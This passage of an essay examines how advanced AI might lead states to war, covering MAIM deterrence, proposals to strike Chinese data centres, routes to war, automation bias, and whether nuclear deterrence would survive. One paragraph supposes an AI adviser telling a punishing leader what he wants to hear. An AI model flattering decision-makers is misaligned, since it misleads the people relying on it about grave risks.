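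Their monopoly finding also poses a problem for MAIM, which relies on the threat of an attack to prevent a monopoly. They consider that kind of attack relatively less likely.

Patell and Guest quote a later defence of the idea, in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". This is the commitment problem again. It gives states good reason to be afraid, but it doesn't follow that they would know when to strike or that striking would work. Patell and Guest object that the argument leaves out the possibility that states could build trust through restraint. Mazarr likewise prefers a combination of restraint, assurance and resilience.

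The objections look stronger than the proposal, at least for physical attacks. Cyber sabotage is more plausible because it is cheaper and easier to deny. But deterrence depends on warnings, and sabotage is a poor warning if the victim can mistake it for an ordinary fault.

### A proposal to consider strikes

In 2026 Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discussed strikes on Chinese data centres as a way to stop China from developing AGI. Collins (2026) reported on the proposal that September in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, an article for the technology site TechRadar. Stokes leaves government agencies to work out which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and says they would have to consider the risk of strikes leading to a general war.

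In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This is weak evidence about whether the United States would start a war with China over AGI, because Iran was already at war and the countries it hit had no nuclear weapons. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be reckless to strike Chinese data centres over how China might use them in the future.

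Hartung's objection concerns the first and last of the four variables, since the United States would be acting on guesses about what AGI could do and what China would do with it. The proposal is also weak on the other two, because a strike might only delay China's programme and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Stokes also raises the option of reverse engineering or stealing China's AGI technology. That would probably be less dangerous than bombing, and it would reduce the American disadvantage directly rather than trying to hold China back. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts think espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to start a war to prevent or preserve a monopoly, since a rival could steal the technology within months. But better security against theft could make a monopoly last longer and give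 the state without AGI more reason to use force.

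## Other routes to war, and whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Preventive attack is one of six routes to war that Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak considered in their July 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The other five are aggression by a state that AI has made stronger, a war that leaders start because AI makes the likely losses look small, a war to distract people from turmoil at home, an accident with an autonomous weapon, and a war that leaders choose because AI distorts their judgement. They think AI probably won't cause a major war by any of these routes, but they worry most about shifts in power and distorted judgement.

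In a paper for RAND's 2025 volume with Perry World House, Mueller argued that AI would cause a war that would not otherwise happen only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. Hostility between states has always been common, but wars between them are rare, especially since 1945. Anyone who argues that AI will cause a war by creating new fears and grievances therefore also has to explain why deterrence would fail.

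### Aggression by a stronger state

A country that gained a large military advantage from AI might use it to take something its leaders already wanted, if its armed forces could exploit the advantage before rivals caught up. Ambition matters as well as strength; for example, the United States could defeat Japan, but nobody expects it to try.

Nuclear weapons also limit what a stronger state can take. Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, thinks AGI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. It might also help against a nuclear power if the territory mattered little to that power. One of Fearon's examples is China trying to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That seems the most plausible version of this route to war, because China could hope to win without threatening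 the survival of the United States.

Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders once more than one state had it, since attackers are exposed to better surveillance and firepower as they advance. An invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed. But American ships would also have to cross open water to help Taiwan, so the same effect could help China once its troops were ashore.

### Wars that look cheap

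Robots could make leaders more willing to fight because fewer soldiers would die. This would matter most if fear of casualties were leaders' main reason for not fighting and the enemy had no other way to hurt their country. A war between the United States and China wouldn't meet those conditions. Each could sink the other's ships, disrupt its trade and attack its cities, however many robots were at the front.

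Some evidence also suggests that robots don't make the public keener on war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation from RAND's graduate school, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. The result comes from a single scenario in a country where the public has little control over decisions about war, so it is better evidence about public opinion than about what leaders would do.

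The worry is more convincing for small operations. American drone strikes in Pakistan went on for years, partly because no pilots were at risk, and a small operation against a rival's ally could grow into a larger conflict. AI might also make leaders more cautious. Fearon points out that if both sides get better at hacking military systems, neither can be sure its own systems will work, which makes starting a complex operation riskier.

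### Turmoil at home

If AI put millions of people out of work, a government might start a war to rally the public. It would have to think that fighting was safer than dealing with the unrest directly, which is hard to believe if the enemy has nuclear weapons. Burdette and his co-authors point to Franklin Roosevelt, who focused on recovery at home during the Depression.

Roosevelt is a selective example, though. The same Depression helped bring Hitler to power and strengthened the militarists in Japan, which seized Manchuria in 1931. Economic collapse can change who governs a country, and the new leaders may want a war for their own reasons, not simply to distract the public. This slower process seems more worrying than a deliberate distraction. Argentina's military government tried something close to a distraction when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, but it lost the war and then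 fell from power.

### Accidents with autonomous weapons

An autonomous drone might misidentify a ship and sink it. This would start a major war only if the victim's government decided that the attack was deliberate, or that it had to retaliate anyway, and both governments then kept escalating.

Governments have usually stopped well before that point. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said the pilot had made a mistake, and the United States did not retaliate. However, the Reagan administration had a reason to accept the apology, because it was leaning toward Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War. A closer precedent is the collision of an American surveillance aircraft with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. The Chinese pilot died and China detained the American crew, but the two governments settled the matter in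 11 days. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident.

That record comes from accidents involving one pilot or one crew. Autonomous weapons running the same software could make the same mistake in many places at once, which would look much more like a planned attack. They could also return fire before anyone had time to call the other side. The record is therefore more reassuring about isolated accidents in peacetime than about a crisis in which both sides have large autonomous forces close together.

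### Distorted judgement

AI could contribute to a war without controlling any weapons. Leaders might rely on it to interpret a rival's actions, and it might mislead them in ways their advisers don't catch. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and to overlook problems it hasn't flagged.

An incident in spring 2026 shows how this could happen. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the military was preparing to board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when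 someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

That may exaggerate the danger. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest, as it did after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999. The account also relies on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how the analyst used AI. False intelligence about weapons programmes is older than AI, as the invasion of Iraq in 2003 showed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating there had always been bad intelligence officers. AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where their information came from.

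The problem is especially serious for nuclear warning because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. Even if the system never misses an attack, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. An officer who assumes an alarm is 99.9% likely to be real is wrong, because the chance is only about 0.1%.

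In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, he understood how the satellite system worked and knew that it could fail. An official who receives a 94% probability of a launch from an AI model, with no way to reconstruct its reasoning, has much less to go on. Similarly, if an AI recommends striking first in six of ten wargame simulations, planners may treat the 60% as a fact about the world, when it reflects only the game's assumptions.

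Distorted judgement seems more dangerous than an accident because it can affect every other route to war. A badly advised leader might overestimate an advantage, expect an easy victory or mistake an accident for an attack. Shifts in power are worrying because they can tempt the stronger state to exploit its position and the weaker one to attack before it falls further behind.

AI could also reduce misperception. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's value lies in mapping how a crisis might develop, rather than in predicting the outcome. Staffs that now examine a handful of scenarios could examine millions, with separate models for escalation, military effectiveness and the adversary's perceptions. An AI adviser also has no career to protect, so it might raise an objection that a junior officer would keep quiet about.

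How much this helps depends on the leader. A leader who punishes people for bad news can probably get an AI that tells him what he wants to hear. Mueller attributes major wars largely to clever leaders who made poor decisions despite reasonably good information, and he doubts that AI will solve this. Automation bias might at least decline with experience, since *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as users learn more about it. But the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models may leave its staff little time to learn how one model fails before they must switch to the next.

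### What a disarming strike would require

The threat of nuclear retaliation is a major reason to doubt most of these routes. Burdette and his co-authors think even advanced AI is unlikely to remove that threat. An attacker would have to find and hit nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons and intercept the rest, or disable the command system that would order their launch.

Suppose the enemy has 200 nuclear missiles. An attacker with excellent AI locates 95% of them and destroys 95% of those it locates, so about 20 survive. If its missile defences stop 80% of the survivors, about four reach their targets, and the chance that none gets through is 2%. Even if the attacker located 99% of the missiles and destroyed 99% of those, it would have to intercept more than 97% of the rest to raise that chance to 90%.

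Those figures treat the outcome for each missile as independent. But a sensor that can find one submarine may be able to find them all, so complete success could be more likely than the calculation suggests. In that case, the attacker would be risking its cities on a system it had never used in war. Fearon argues that the whole operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, with no realistic way to test them together, and that a simulation would depend on assumptions nobody could check.

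The targets also move. A missile can take half an hour to cross the Pacific, and in that time a truck-mounted launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be 30 kilometres away. A single American Ohio-class submarine carries 20 missiles, so overlooking one submarine could ruin the plan. Geist thinks decoys would defeat attempts to track nuclear forces for much the same reasons they would prolong the fog of war in a conventional battle, and Fearon broadly agrees. If submarines did become easy to find at sea, states could try hiding them elsewhere. Fearon passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

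An attacker could target the command system instead of trying to find every weapon. Fearon thinks the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. States can isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks and keep codes on paper. Isolation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet virus reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant. But some forces can act even if their government is gone. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that situation.

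Another problem with missile defence is that nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Russia developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American defences. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. But that raid damaged bombers belonging to Russia's nuclear forces, so similar attacks could also weaken a state's deterrent.

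If a country can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, even an enormous AI advantage over it has limits. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares an intense dispute between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can prevail even if it is weaker, so a war over Taiwan is still possible. Nuclear threats are also less believable as a response to small attacks. Mueller expects such threats to deter a large missile strike on American AI facilities, but not necessarily a cyberattack that is limited or hard to trace.

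Burdette's work on AI deals with nuclear forces only briefly. The *Bulletin* article is short, and the January 2026 warfare report is about conventional and cyber competition. The detailed case that deterrence would survive comes mostly from Fearon and Geist.

### When a partial capability is enough

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are less confident about deterrence. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, they argue that a rival's progress toward superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming strike. A superintelligent system might find a method nobody has thought of and use it before the other side could respond. Fearon replies that if one can assume any capability that physics allows, no policy offers protection and there is nothing left to analyse. This is a fair objection to the method, but it doesn't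 show that such a system is impossible.

A better argument against relying on deterrence is that AI could undermine it without working perfectly. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a RAND report's warning that a system for tracking nuclear launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. A state that fears losing its missiles may build more of them, keep them on higher alert or allow local commanders to launch them. Each of these steps makes retaliation more certain and an unintended launch more likely.

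The example of 200 missiles shows how a partial capability that would never lead a government to start a war in peacetime could still lead it to strike first if it feared an attack. Losing four cities would be ruinous, but if leaders believe that the enemy is about to fire all 200 missiles, striking first and losing four cities may look better than waiting. Fearon accepts that reciprocal fear in a crisis is a more likely danger than a planned attack, and recommends making second-strike forces more robust. This would help even if the fear were mistaken, because a government that trusts its submarines to survive has less reason to fire early or automate its response.

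China may have more to fear than the United States, because its arsenal is much smaller. American efforts to track Chinese launchers could therefore do more harm than officials in Washington expect, even if the United States does not intend to strike first.

### Human control

Fear of AI in nuclear decision-making helped move the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The best-known safeguard is the US–China statement of November 2024 on keeping nuclear launches under human control. It rules out the simplest disaster, a machine that fires on its own, but it doesn't cover the intelligence and warnings a human would use to decide. Neither country can easily check whether the other is complying.

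Human control can also mean very little in practice. Keating cites a *+972 Magazine* report that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified bombing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Humans also made the decisions about the Chinese ship. In that case, requiring a second analyst to trace the claim to its original source before any aircraft took off would have helped more than a rule about who gives the order.
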